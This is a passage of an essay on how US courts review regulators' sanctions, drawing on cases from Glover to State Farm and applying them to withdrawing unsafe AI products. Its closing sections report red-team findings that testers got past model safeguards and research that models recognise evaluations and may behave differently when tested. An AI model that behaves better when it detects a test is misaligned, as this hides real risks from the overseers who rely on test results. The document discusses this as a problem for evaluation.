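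*Glover* suits a regulator that starts with mild measures. The company had received repeated warnings and the suspension lasted less than three weeks, so the department could easily explain why it had moved to a harsher measure. If an AI company ignored a letter like the one the FDA sent about the SeniorLife app, the agency could give the same explanation. Courts will rarely review such a letter when the agency sends it, but it can help to justify a severe sanction later.

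### Harsh sanctions need more explanation

The Court's approval of a 20-day suspension left open how judges should treat a permanent ban. In *Steadman v. SEC* (1979), the SEC had barred Charles Steadman, who ran several mutual funds, from the business for life after finding that he hid conflicts of interest from investors. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency using its most drastic sanctions must show in detail why milder ones would not protect the public. It sent the ban back for a new decision and told the agency to consider how serious the violations were, whether they were deliberate or repeated, whether Steadman accepted that he had done wrong, and whether his work would give him chances to do it again. The Supreme Court later reviewed only how strong the SEC's evidence had to be.

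Under *Steadman*, judges do not decide whether a milder sanction would be better, so an agency may impose the same sanction again if it gives fuller reasons. In 2013, the D.C. Circuit sent back a lifetime ban on John Saad, a securities salesman who had claimed false expenses, because the SEC had ignored facts in his favour. The court upheld the ban in 2020.

In 2020, on President Trump's instructions, the Commerce Department prohibited US companies from doing business with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. A federal judge in Washington blocked the prohibitions that December while the case continued. Congress had excluded "informational materials" from the emergency powers the department was using, a protection that Legion later invoked in its suit over the Anthropic order. The judge also found that the department had probably acted arbitrarily, because it had not adequately considered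 obvious alternatives to a ban. A new administration withdrew the ban before an appeals court could rule.

The maker of the health chatbot that gave dangerous doses could use both cases to argue that withdrawal is the most drastic measure available and that the agency never explained why blocking questions about doses would not work. Under *Glover* alone, the withdrawal would probably survive, since the test results were accurate and the danger was real. But *Steadman* binds only courts in the Fifth Circuit and in Alabama, Florida and Georgia, which belonged to that circuit in 1979, and it concerned a person's exclusion from a profession. An agency could reply that the maker can return once it has fixed the chatbot, so the withdrawal resembles a suspension more than a lifetime ban. The maker's chances would then depend on how fully the judge expected the agency to respond to the proposal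 to block questions about doses, which has been disputed since the *State Farm* ruling of 1983.

### Orders that a company can obey

An agency may order a company to make its product safer instead of banning it, but such an order can fail for a different reason. An employee of LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file containing the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the laboratory to set up a data-security programme that was "reasonably designed" to protect such information.

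In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, cancelled the FTC's order requiring a laboratory to run a reasonable security programme. The judges assumed that LabMD's security had been unlawfully poor, but objected that the order did not tell it to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying, a judge would have to hear experts from both sides and decide whether some missing safeguard made the programme unreasonable. Through repeated hearings, the judge would end up managing the company's security. The Supreme Court had already said in 1941 that a cease-and-desist order must describe the forbidden acts with reasonable specificity, and a company can face heavy penalties for disobeying one.

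An order to make a chatbot "reasonably safe for children" would have the same weakness. An order to block sexual content for users under 18 and keep records of failures would be much easier to defend. But to write the specific version, the agency has to know which safeguards work, and its instructions may be out of date after the next model release. An order to withdraw the chatbot completely is clear and requires none of that knowledge. So *LabMD* might push an agency with few engineers towards the harsher measure, although the judges were trying to protect companies from impossible demands. In 2020, though, a senior FTC official said the ruling was one reason the agency's data-security orders had become more specific, and that the orders also relied on outside assessors to check compliance.

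### Sanctions the statute does not offer

An agency can choose only among measures that Congress has made available, and since *Loper Bright* judges have decided for themselves which measures those are. Agencies keep the discretion recognized in *Glover*, because the Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress may leave a choice to an agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate" or "reasonable". Judges then have to determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency reasoned properly within them. The livestock statute, with its "reasonable specified period", clearly grants such discretion. A judge today would decide independently whether the department could suspend a careless company, but would still let the department choose between 20 days and 30.

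For decades the FTC asked judges to make companies repay customers, relying on a provision that lets courts issue a "permanent injunction". In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the provision allows orders to stop unlawful conduct but not orders to pay money, regardless of how suitable repayment was as a remedy.

Some sanctions against companies over their use of AI have never had this check. In 2021, the FTC required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. In 2023, it barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. Both companies settled, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could have imposed those terms without their agreement. A company fighting an order to delete an expensive model would probably first argue that the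 FTC lacked the power to issue it, because the judge would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

### Fines and the right to a jury

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", meaning the kinds of case that English courts traditionally heard with juries. For decades, some agencies imposed fines after hearings before their own judges. The SEC, for example, fined the hedge fund manager George Jarkesy $300,000 in this way for misleading investors. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that he was entitled to a jury, because the SEC's claim closely resembled an ordinary fraud lawsuit and courts of law traditionally imposed fines meant to punish.

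Two years later, the Court examined a different procedure, used by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). AT&T and Verizon had been selling customers' location data through intermediaries to companies such as roadside assistance services. In 2018, reporters revealed that a Missouri sheriff had used one of the services receiving this data to find people's phones, after uploading irrelevant documents in place of a warrant. The FCC ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million. Both paid under protest and went to court. AT&T won in the Fifth Circuit, and Verizon lost in the Second.

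On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's procedure in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc* by eight votes to one, reasoning that the companies had never been obliged to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, charge interest or punish a company for ignoring its order, and it may not hold an unpaid order against the company in later proceedings. To collect, it has to refer the case to the Department of Justice, which may sue within five years or decide not to. If the department sues, a jury hears everything afresh, "as if the Commission never found any facts at all". The SEC, by contrast, could take Jarkesy's fine from his wages.

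Justice Thomas agreed that the law should work this way in future but thought the result unfair to the two companies. The FCC had told them in capital letters that they were liable, given them 30 days to pay and insisted that no jury was necessary. Several courts had refused to let companies challenge the FCC's legal conclusions in a collection suit, and no carrier had ever had a jury trial in one. Josh Blackman, writing on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), complained that the Chief Justice had agreed with the carriers about the law and ruled for the FCC anyway. The majority did not decide whether the companies could recover their money by arguing that the orders had misled them. In August the Court denied Verizon's request for a rehearing.

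A fined company can now choose how a court reviews its case. If it pays, appeals judges review the order on the administrative record, under the deferential APA test. If it refuses and the government sues, the agency's findings carry no weight, and in Thomas's view the company can also contest the size of the fine. According to AP's *Supreme Court sides with Trump administration on federal regulation of telecom companies* (2026), the government's concession that payment was optional could shift the regulatory landscape.

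### In-house hearings without a fine

In *Intuit, Incorporated v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the Fifth Circuit applied *Jarkesy* to an order that involved no money. Intuit had advertised its TurboTax software as free, although most Americans' tax returns were too complicated for the free version. The FTC first sued in a federal court in California. When the judge refused a preliminary injunction, the agency dropped the lawsuit and brought the case before its own administrative law judge, where it had more success, according to Notice & Comment. The FTC then barred Intuit for 20 years from advertising any product as free unless it met detailed conditions.

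The Fifth Circuit cancelled the order on 20 March. Under *Jarkesy*, an agency may decide disputes about "public rights", such as immigration, tariffs and patents, but only a court may decide claims that resemble traditional lawsuits between private parties. The judges thought that deceptive advertising was close enough to fraud to belong in court, and that an order to stop was much like an injunction. They told the FTC to pursue the case in federal court, where it might need stronger evidence and would have to explain why any order was necessary when Intuit had stopped running the advertisements years earlier.

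The Constitutional Accountability Center, a legal advocacy group, argues that this is a mistake, because the lawmakers who created the FTC stressed that its orders would apply only to future conduct. Jarkesy's fine, by contrast, punished him for past conduct. The Department of Justice (2026) nevertheless told Congress in June that it would not ask the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling. It noted that the parties had not fully argued the difference between fines and orders to stop, and that the ruling covered only deceptive advertising.

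The Fifth Circuit's ruling could still have a national effect, since a company can challenge an FTC order in any circuit where it does business, and large AI companies do business in Texas. The ruling also makes it harder to recover money for customers. Cooley's *Fifth Circuit Holds FTC Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claims Is Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that after *AMG*, the FTC usually had to obtain a final order in-house and then take it to federal court. The in-house step is no longer available for advertising claims in that circuit. If the FTC accused a chatbot company of exaggerating its product's safety, it would have to start in court. If it argued instead that the product was unfairly dangerous to children, the ruling would leave open whether it could start in-house.

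### Are fines becoming harder to impose than restrictions?

US courts probably leave federal agencies less freedom to impose fines than to suspend permits. The SEC can no longer fine people for fraud in-house, and the FCC can announce a fine but needs a jury to collect it from a company that refuses to pay. Agencies that issue permits have kept more freedom because courts treat permits as public rights, as the Fifth Circuit accepted in *Intuit*. An agency could therefore suspend a permit after its own hearing and defend the suspension under *Glover*, while a much smaller fine would entitle the company to a jury, because the Seventh Amendment right depends on the kind of lawsuit and not on how much the sanction costs.

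This gives agencies a reason to prefer restrictions, though a weaker one for AI than for banks or broadcasters. No federal agency issues a general licence to release an AI model, so there is usually no permit to suspend. The exceptions are FDA approval, which medical devices may need, and export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic. If Congress required licences for advanced models, the agency that issued them would gain the kind of sanction that courts review most leniently.

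Whether an agency can impose fines without a jury also depends on the type of rule it enforces. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Supreme Court let a workplace-safety agency fine a company over an unsupported trench without a jury. *Jarkesy* distinguished that case because the safety rules resembled a detailed building code and had no equivalent in traditional lawsuits, although the majority also criticised it. If the Court leaves *Atlas Roofing* in place, an agency enforcing precise technical rules about testing or securing AI models would have a better chance of imposing fines without a jury than one enforcing a general ban on deception.

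Many fines never reach a jury because companies settle. The Supreme Court's rulings are too recent to show whether companies will hold out longer or agencies will ask for less. But a company can now credibly threaten to refuse to pay a fine, whereas a company whose product is off the market loses money until it settles or wins.

### Bans that affect speech

Courts can apply a stricter test than *Glover* to an order that restricts speech. In 2024 Congress passed a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. TikTok argued that the law violated the First Amendment and that milder steps, including disclosure to users and limits on sharing data with China, would deal with the risk.

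In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, and found that the government's concern about China collecting data on 170 million US users was unrelated to what those users said or watched. They therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The government does not have to choose the least restrictive option. The justices rejected TikTok's proposed alternatives because they gave the government room to choose among several workable solutions.

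The legal test only partly explains the contrast with 2020. The APA doesn't require Congress to explain its choices. Congress had also spent years on the issue and received classified briefings. An agency that issued the same ban would have to defend its reasoning on its own record.

Regulators would have much less freedom if a judge decided that an order targeted the content of speech, because the government would then normally have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The health chatbot's maker could demand that the court itself compare withdrawal with a block on dose questions. That argument depends on treating a chatbot's answers as protected speech, which a federal judge in Florida declined to do in May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. A regulator could also argue that it is policing a defective product, and that argument is stronger when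 a chatbot gives wrong doses than when it gives political opinions.

### Robotaxis and the name "Autopilot"

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has a kind of power over AI that most federal agencies lack, because self-driving cars need its permits and carmakers and dealers need its licences. The state also avoids the problems raised in *Jarkesy* and *Intuit*, because neither the Seventh Amendment nor the limits on federal agencies' judicial powers apply to state agencies.

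Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one collided with a fire engine in 2023, California's DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, according to InsideEVs. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her another 20 feet. According to The Drive's *California Suspends Cruise Robotaxi Operations Over Risk to Public Safety*, the DMV complained that Cruise did not at first hand over the footage of the dragging, and that officials learned of it from another agency. Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and had not mentioned the dragging.

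The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, effective immediately and with no set end (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver (IoT World Today, *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*). No court ruled on the suspension, but it would have been hard to overturn under a test like the one in *Glover*, because the DMV had already tried a milder measure, could point to a serious injury, and still allowed the safest form of testing. Cruise's best objection would have been that the suspension had no end date, because the livestock statute in *Glover* allowed only a "specified period".

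Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in fines over its incomplete reports of the crash: $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 in a criminal case. That was a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. The suspension ended Cruise's driverless service in San Francisco. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, partly because of cost and competition.

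In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers by advertising cars that could not drive themselves under the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". Tesla replied that it had "clearly and consistently" told customers to supervise the cars, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge found the names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days.

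The DMV accepted the findings but reduced the sanction. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced that Tesla would keep its manufacturing licence and had 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing, and the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on 17 February 2026 that there would be no suspension. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", the sort of explanatory wording that the Supreme Court had told the FTC to consider for Alpacuna overcoats.

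Tesla sued anyway, claiming in a complaint dated 13 February that the DMV had "wrongfully and baselessly" called it a false advertiser, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling*. *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser* (Konnath, 2026) reports that Tesla asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order. No ruling has been reported. With the suspension gone, the dispute is mainly about the finding of false advertising, which could matter in other lawsuits over crashes and advertising.

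When an agency takes away an established licence, California judges can weigh the evidence of a violation for themselves, but they normally leave the penalty alone unless the agency clearly abused its discretion. If the DMV had carried out the 30-day suspension, Tesla would probably have had a better chance arguing that the names of its driver-assistance features misled nobody than arguing that 30 days was too long.

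## What do courts do when the choice rests on uncertain science?

When the Department of Agriculture suspended Glover's stockyard and California suspended Cruise's permits, nobody seriously doubted that the stockyard's scales had given false weights or that the car had dragged a pedestrian. But regulators of new products often have to act before they know how much harm a product does or whether a milder measure would prevent it. Between 1976 and 1991, US judges settled most of what they expect from such regulators, in cases about leaded petrol, nuclear waste, car safety and asbestos.

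### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make the fuel burn better in powerful engines. By the early 1970s about 90% of US motor petrol contained lead, and exhaust produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Lead is poisonous in large amounts, but it was hard to prove that the amounts in exhaust made people ill. The Clean Air Act let the EPA control or prohibit any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the agency ordered refiners to cut lead in steps over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon.

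The EPA could not fill the gaps in its evidence. Researchers could not isolate the effect of exhaust fumes because people also absorb lead from food, and some children eat flakes of old paint. Everybody breathed the fumes, so there was no unexposed group for comparison, and giving volunteers dangerous doses would have been unethical. The agency built its case from estimates of how much lead an average adult absorbs, blood tests on people who worked near traffic, such as police officers and car park attendants, and two small laboratory studies that accounted for what the volunteers ate. It also suspected that children were swallowing lead that had settled in street dust. The lead manufacturers relied on a study of seven cities, which had found few adults with high lead levels in their blood.

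A three-judge panel struck the rule down. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the panel wanted factual proof that exhaust fumes add a measurable amount of lead to people's bodies, and that this amount seriously threatens the health of a large part of the population. The full D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

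Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it, so by using the word "endanger" Congress must have wanted the EPA to act before it was certain of harm. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a small chance of grave harm could justify a rule, as could a larger chance of lesser harm. The agency did not need "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect". It could reason from trends and incomplete data, but not from "hunches or wild guesses". The precautionary principle in EU law is similar.

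Wright also did not look for one decisive study, and accepted many imperfect studies that supported the same conclusion. The EPA reasonably discounted the seven-city study because surveys of that kind miss real effects more often than they produce false ones. The record ran to more than 10,000 pages, and the majority admitted that it might also have upheld a decision not to regulate lead.

The judges still had to read the evidence. Wright thought courts must work harder in more technical cases, since judges who do not understand the studies cannot tell whether an agency used them rationally. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but worried about "technically illiterate judges" second-guessing scientists. He preferred to check whether the agency had exposed its evidence and assumptions to open debate. Judge Leventhal replied that Congress gives agencies broad powers partly because it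 expects courts to supervise their use. This disagreement between Bazelon and Leventhal recurs whenever an agency regulates something new, and it would recur with AI.

The mildness of the measure also helped the EPA. Wright pointed out that the agency had ordered a gradual reduction, not an outright ban on leaded petrol. He compared the case with *Reserve Mining*, in which another appeals court had weaker evidence that a company's waste in Lake Superior could cause cancer, and gave the company reasonable time to stop dumping it.

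Congress approved of *Ethyl*, and in 1977 it rewrote the statute to cover emissions that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. Later measurements also supported the EPA. Average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. The majority's "great deference" to the agency's reading of "will endanger" is now out of date. Since *Loper Bright*, judges would decide for themselves what those words mean, though they would probably still defer to the agency on whether lead posed a significant risk.

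### A nuclear waste store that nobody had built

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court gave an optimistic agency even more freedom than *Ethyl* had given a cautious one. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing boards to weigh the environmental effects of a new power plant, and the Commission had told them to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak. The United States had no permanent store, so the Commission was predicting how one would perform once built hundreds of metres down in a bed of salt. It described the evidence that a suitable site existed as "tentative but favorable".

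The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the boards should be able to take the uncertainty into account when licensing each plant. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none.

Justice O'Connor gave three reasons. First, the Commission was using the assumption only to license plants, and would choose a site and a storage method separately. Second, the assumption was one entry in a table that deliberately overstated other risks, for example by supposing that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before the store was sealed. Third, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

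The last of these reasons, which agencies like to quote, is misleading on its own. The Commission had published the ways water might reach the waste, including faults in the rock, a meteor strike and human digging, and had explained why it thought them improbable. An agency that concealed its doubts would have a weaker claim to the same deference. The decision under review also made it easier to build power plants. Deference to predictions helps whichever side the agency has taken, and the agency can be wrong. More than forty years later, the US still has no permanent store for the spent fuel from its power plants.

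### Cars without airbags

Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the same justices showed that an agency could not win simply by pointing to uncertainty. In 1982, 46,300 people died in US motor accidents, and most drivers did not wear seatbelts. The Department of Transportation had decided in 1977 to require protection that worked without any action by the driver. Carmakers could install either airbags or automatic belts, which were attached to the door and closed around the passenger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the department, expected this to prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

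In 1981, under a new president, NHTSA cancelled the requirement before it took effect. The agency had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but carmakers now planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach those belts and leave them off. NHTSA said that it could not reliably predict even a small rise in belt use, and that the $1 billion cost was therefore unreasonable. Insurance companies sued.

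All nine justices agreed in the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co* (1983) that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, at least in part. Justice White listed four ways in which an agency normally fails the arbitrary-and-capricious test. They are easiest to follow with the health chatbot that gave dangerous doses:

- The agency relies on factors that Congress did not want it to consider. It withdraws the chatbot because the maker has criticised the government.
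- It ignores an important part of the problem. Its decision never mentions the maker's offer to block questions about doses.
- Its explanation contradicts its own evidence. It says that users can get round the block, but its logs show that every attempt failed.
- Its conclusion is too implausible to count as expert judgment. It infers from six wrong doses that the chatbot could help someone to build a nuclear weapon.

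NHTSA had ignored an important part of the problem. If the detachable belts were useless, the obvious answer was to stop accepting them and require airbags, which NHTSA still believed to be effective. Its published explanation did not discuss that option. In court, the government's lawyers offered reasons for rejecting it, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars. The justices would not consider those reasons, because an agency has to defend its decision with the reasons it gave at the time.

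White kept the duty to consider alternatives fairly narrow. An agency need not discuss every possible option. NHTSA had to discuss airbags because they were already part of the rule it was cancelling and because it had found them to be worth their cost. Airbags would have been less drastic than scrapping the rule but more expensive for carmakers, so the duty does not always favour the company. The agency would have to answer the chatbot maker's proposal to block dose questions if it received the proposal during its investigation, but probably not if the maker's lawyers first thought of it in court.

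The justices disagreed about the uncertain evidence. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with ordinary ones. NHTSA replied that the cars in the surveys would not start unless the belts were fastened, and that their buyers were not typical. The Court left that point to the agency, since judging how far a field study applies to other people is a matter for experts. But five justices held that NHTSA could not justify cancelling the rule merely by citing "substantial uncertainty". It had overlooked that an automatic belt, unlike an ordinary one, keeps working until somebody detaches it, so people who did nothing would stay protected. It also needed to explain why it had not looked for more evidence before cancelling the rule.

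Justice Rehnquist and three other justices thought that NHTSA had adequately explained its decision about the detachable belts. Rehnquist added that an election is a perfectly reasonable basis for an agency to reassess the costs and benefits of its rules. After the ruling, the Secretary of Transportation again required automatic protection, phased in over four years from September 1986, as the Department of Justice later told the Supreme Court.

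### The asbestos ban

Asbestos resists fire, but inhaling its fibres can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. After ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies, the EPA in 1989 banned almost all products containing asbestos, in three stages over seven years. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives by 2000, or 148 if lives saved in later years were discounted. The ban would cost between $450 million and $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million for each life saved.

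The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 gave the EPA a list of measures, from a total ban to warning labels and record-keeping, and required it to use "the least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit set aside most of the agency's asbestos ban. The court objected to how the EPA had arrived at a ban. It did not doubt that asbestos was dangerous, and it left disputed scientific questions, such as whether all types of asbestos were equally harmful, to the agency.

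The EPA had compared a world without new rules with a world without asbestos. It had considered and rejected labels and stricter workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. The five versions of the ban it examined differed only in their dates. The agency saw little point in studying milder measures in detail because it believed no exposure to asbestos was completely safe. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk. They said the EPA should have started with the mildest measure and worked upwards, estimating the costs and benefits each time, and could not "simply skip several rungs". The EPA also needed the strongest justification because it had chosen the harshest measure.

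The average cost per life hid large differences between products. The Fifth Circuit used the EPA's own estimates, which covered thirteen years:

| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
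| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives the EPA expected to save, and at a much lower cost. The judges said they might have accepted this part of the ban if only those figures had been in dispute. But a study commissioned by the agency suggested that replacement brakes might be less safe in older cars, and the agency had not worked out how many people might die in crashes as a result. The likeliest replacement for asbestos pipe was plastic, and the workers who make it can be exposed to a chemical that causes cancer. The judges wrote that a death counts the same whether asbestos or its substitute causes it.

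The EPA had also estimated some of the benefits with a method it announced only after the public hearings ended, so the manufacturers had no chance to challenge it. That method accounted for almost 80% of the expected benefit for gaskets.

Two features of the statute limit how far *Corrosion Proof Fittings* applies elsewhere, though regulators sometimes treat it as a general warning against bans. Congress required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure. Congress also told judges to uphold a rule only if "substantial evidence" supported it, which the Fifth Circuit considered a stricter test than the usual one. The EPA would have had a better chance of defending its ban under the wording Congress used for petrol additives.

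The ruling still had severe effects. The court had not forbidden another attempt, and it had suggested that a ban on asbestos brakes in new cars looked reasonable if the EPA completed the missing analysis. But the agency did not try again, so no ban followed. It would have had to estimate the effects of every milder measure on a long list of products, often without data. Rothschild (2024) writes that the EPA never again tried to use the power to prohibit a chemical, and that people long regarded the statute as a dead letter.

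In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome". Under the amended statute, the EPA must first decide, without considering costs, whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk. If it does, the agency must regulate until the risk is no longer unreasonable. The agency considers costs and alternatives when it chooses the measure, but it does not have to rule out every milder one first. Congress kept the "substantial evidence" test.

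In March 2024, the EPA used the new power to ban the last type of asbestos that US companies still imported, giving some users several years to switch. Opponents challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA Fifth Circuit* (2024), business groups cited *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, although Congress had since deleted the statutory words that ruling mainly relied on. In the summer of 2025, the agency said it would reconsider the ban, but a few weeks later it said it would defend it.

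### Recent rulings in both directions

Two recent Supreme Court decisions seem to disagree about how closely judges should check technical work. In 2023 the EPA issued a plan to cut ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. It covered 23 states and set limits based on which controls would improve the air most for the money. Courts then suspended the plan's legal basis in about half of those states. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the EPA had designed the plan to apply unchanged to the remaining states if any dropped out.

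In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal air pollution plan before any lower court had ruled on whether it was lawful. During the public consultation, critics had asked whether the most cost-effective controls would be the same if the plan covered fewer states. Five justices found that the agency had given "no reasoned response" and, citing *State Farm*, held that it had probably ignored an important aspect of the problem. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought that the alleged error "likely had no impact on the plan" (Howe 2024, *Supreme Court blocks EPA's 'Good Neighbor' air pollution rule*). She wrote that upwind states could keep polluting their neighbours for years while the plan was suspended.

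A year later, in May 2025, the Court told judges to defer to agencies' choices about how to study environmental effects under NEPA. The Surface Transportation Board had approved a railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin after studying its environmental effects, as NEPA required. The D.C. Circuit held that the Board should also have considered the extra drilling at one end of the line and the extra refining at the other. The justices reversed that decision 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion summed up judicial review under NEPA "in a word: Deference" (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Emphasizes Agency Deference in NEPA Review*, 2025). It said courts should not "micromanage" how far an agency extends its study or how much detail it includes, provided that its choices fall within "a broad zone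 of reasonableness" (Farella Braun + Martel, *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*).

The two rulings can be reconciled. NEPA obliges an agency to study and publish a project's effects, but leaves it free to approve the project anyway. The ozone plan imposed expensive duties on companies, which the EPA had to justify. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) points out that the Court went beyond *Baltimore Gas* by extending strong deference to almost every decision in a NEPA study, not only scientific predictions. It adds that ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review should still apply if a weak study means the agency did not consider all the relevant factors.

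An agency that took an AI model off the market would be in a similar position to the EPA in *Ohio*. It could cite *Seven County* to defend the number of tests it had run, but it would still have to answer a serious question from the model's maker. Judging by Barrett's complaint, it would have to do so even if the question would not have changed the result.

### What would a regulator know about a dangerous model?

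The evidence against an AI model would come mostly from capability tests, red-team reports and incident data. In a capability test, testers give a model tasks such as finding flaws in software, and often compare its results with those of human experts. A high score shows that the model can do the task in the test, but not that criminals would use it for this or could overcome the other obstacles to an attack. A low score may only mean that the testers used the wrong instructions or tools, or gave up too early.

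Small tests also leave a wide margin of error. The health chatbot recommended a dangerous dose in six of 200 test conversations, or 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If patients asked a million questions about doses, the chatbot could give roughly 10,000 to 60,000 dangerous answers, assuming that patients ask the same sort of questions as the testers.

Suppose the maker adds its block, repeats the 200 conversations and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. The regulator could reasonably say that this doesn't show that the milder measure works. But the maker could run 2,000 conversations in an afternoon, and if all of them were safe, the highest plausible rate would fall to 0.15%. A court might then ask why the regulator would not wait for that test.

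Red-team reports describe deliberate attempts to get past a model's safeguards. A successful attack shows what is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often it will happen, because ordinary users rarely have the same skill or patience. The effort an attack took can therefore be more informative than its success. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its experts had found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. They needed about ten minutes to get help with biological misuse from one model, and more than seven hours from another released six months later. A regulator that reported only that "testers bypassed the safeguards" would leave out this difference.

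Incident data records actual harm, so it avoids the doubts about artificial tests. But it depends on someone noticing the harm, connecting it to the model and reporting it. It also usually doesn't show how much the system was used. US carmakers must report crashes involving driver-assistance systems, but NHTSA warns that the totals are not adjusted for how far each company's cars have travelled. A company with more crashes may have more cars on the road or better equipment for detecting crashes. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. That should improve the data, but the most cautious companies may report the most incidents and so still look the most dangerous.

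### Models that recognise a test

Unlike lead, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that in about 13% of conversations in one automated set of behavioural checks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognising a test, the model sometimes behaved worse.

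The problem had begun to affect outside assessments by early 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and gave no formal verdict. The model commented so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its real behaviour without a lot of further work.

This weakness mostly hurts a company that wants to prove its model is safe. If a model may behave better when it recognises a test, good results are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, but bad results are still worrying. In *Ethyl*, the EPA made a similar argument when it gave less weight to the study that had found little lead in people's blood. But a model might also misbehave because it recognises an absurd scenario as fiction, so the regulator would need to show that its tests were realistic.

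Whether a regulator can reasonably doubt test results also depends on the remedy. If the chatbot's maker had retrained the model to refuse questions about doses, the regulator could fairly suspect that the model refuses more reliably in tests than in use. If the maker had instead put a separate filter in front of the model to remove such questions, the model's ability to recognise a test would not matter, because the questions would never reach it.

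### Where judges should defer and where they should press

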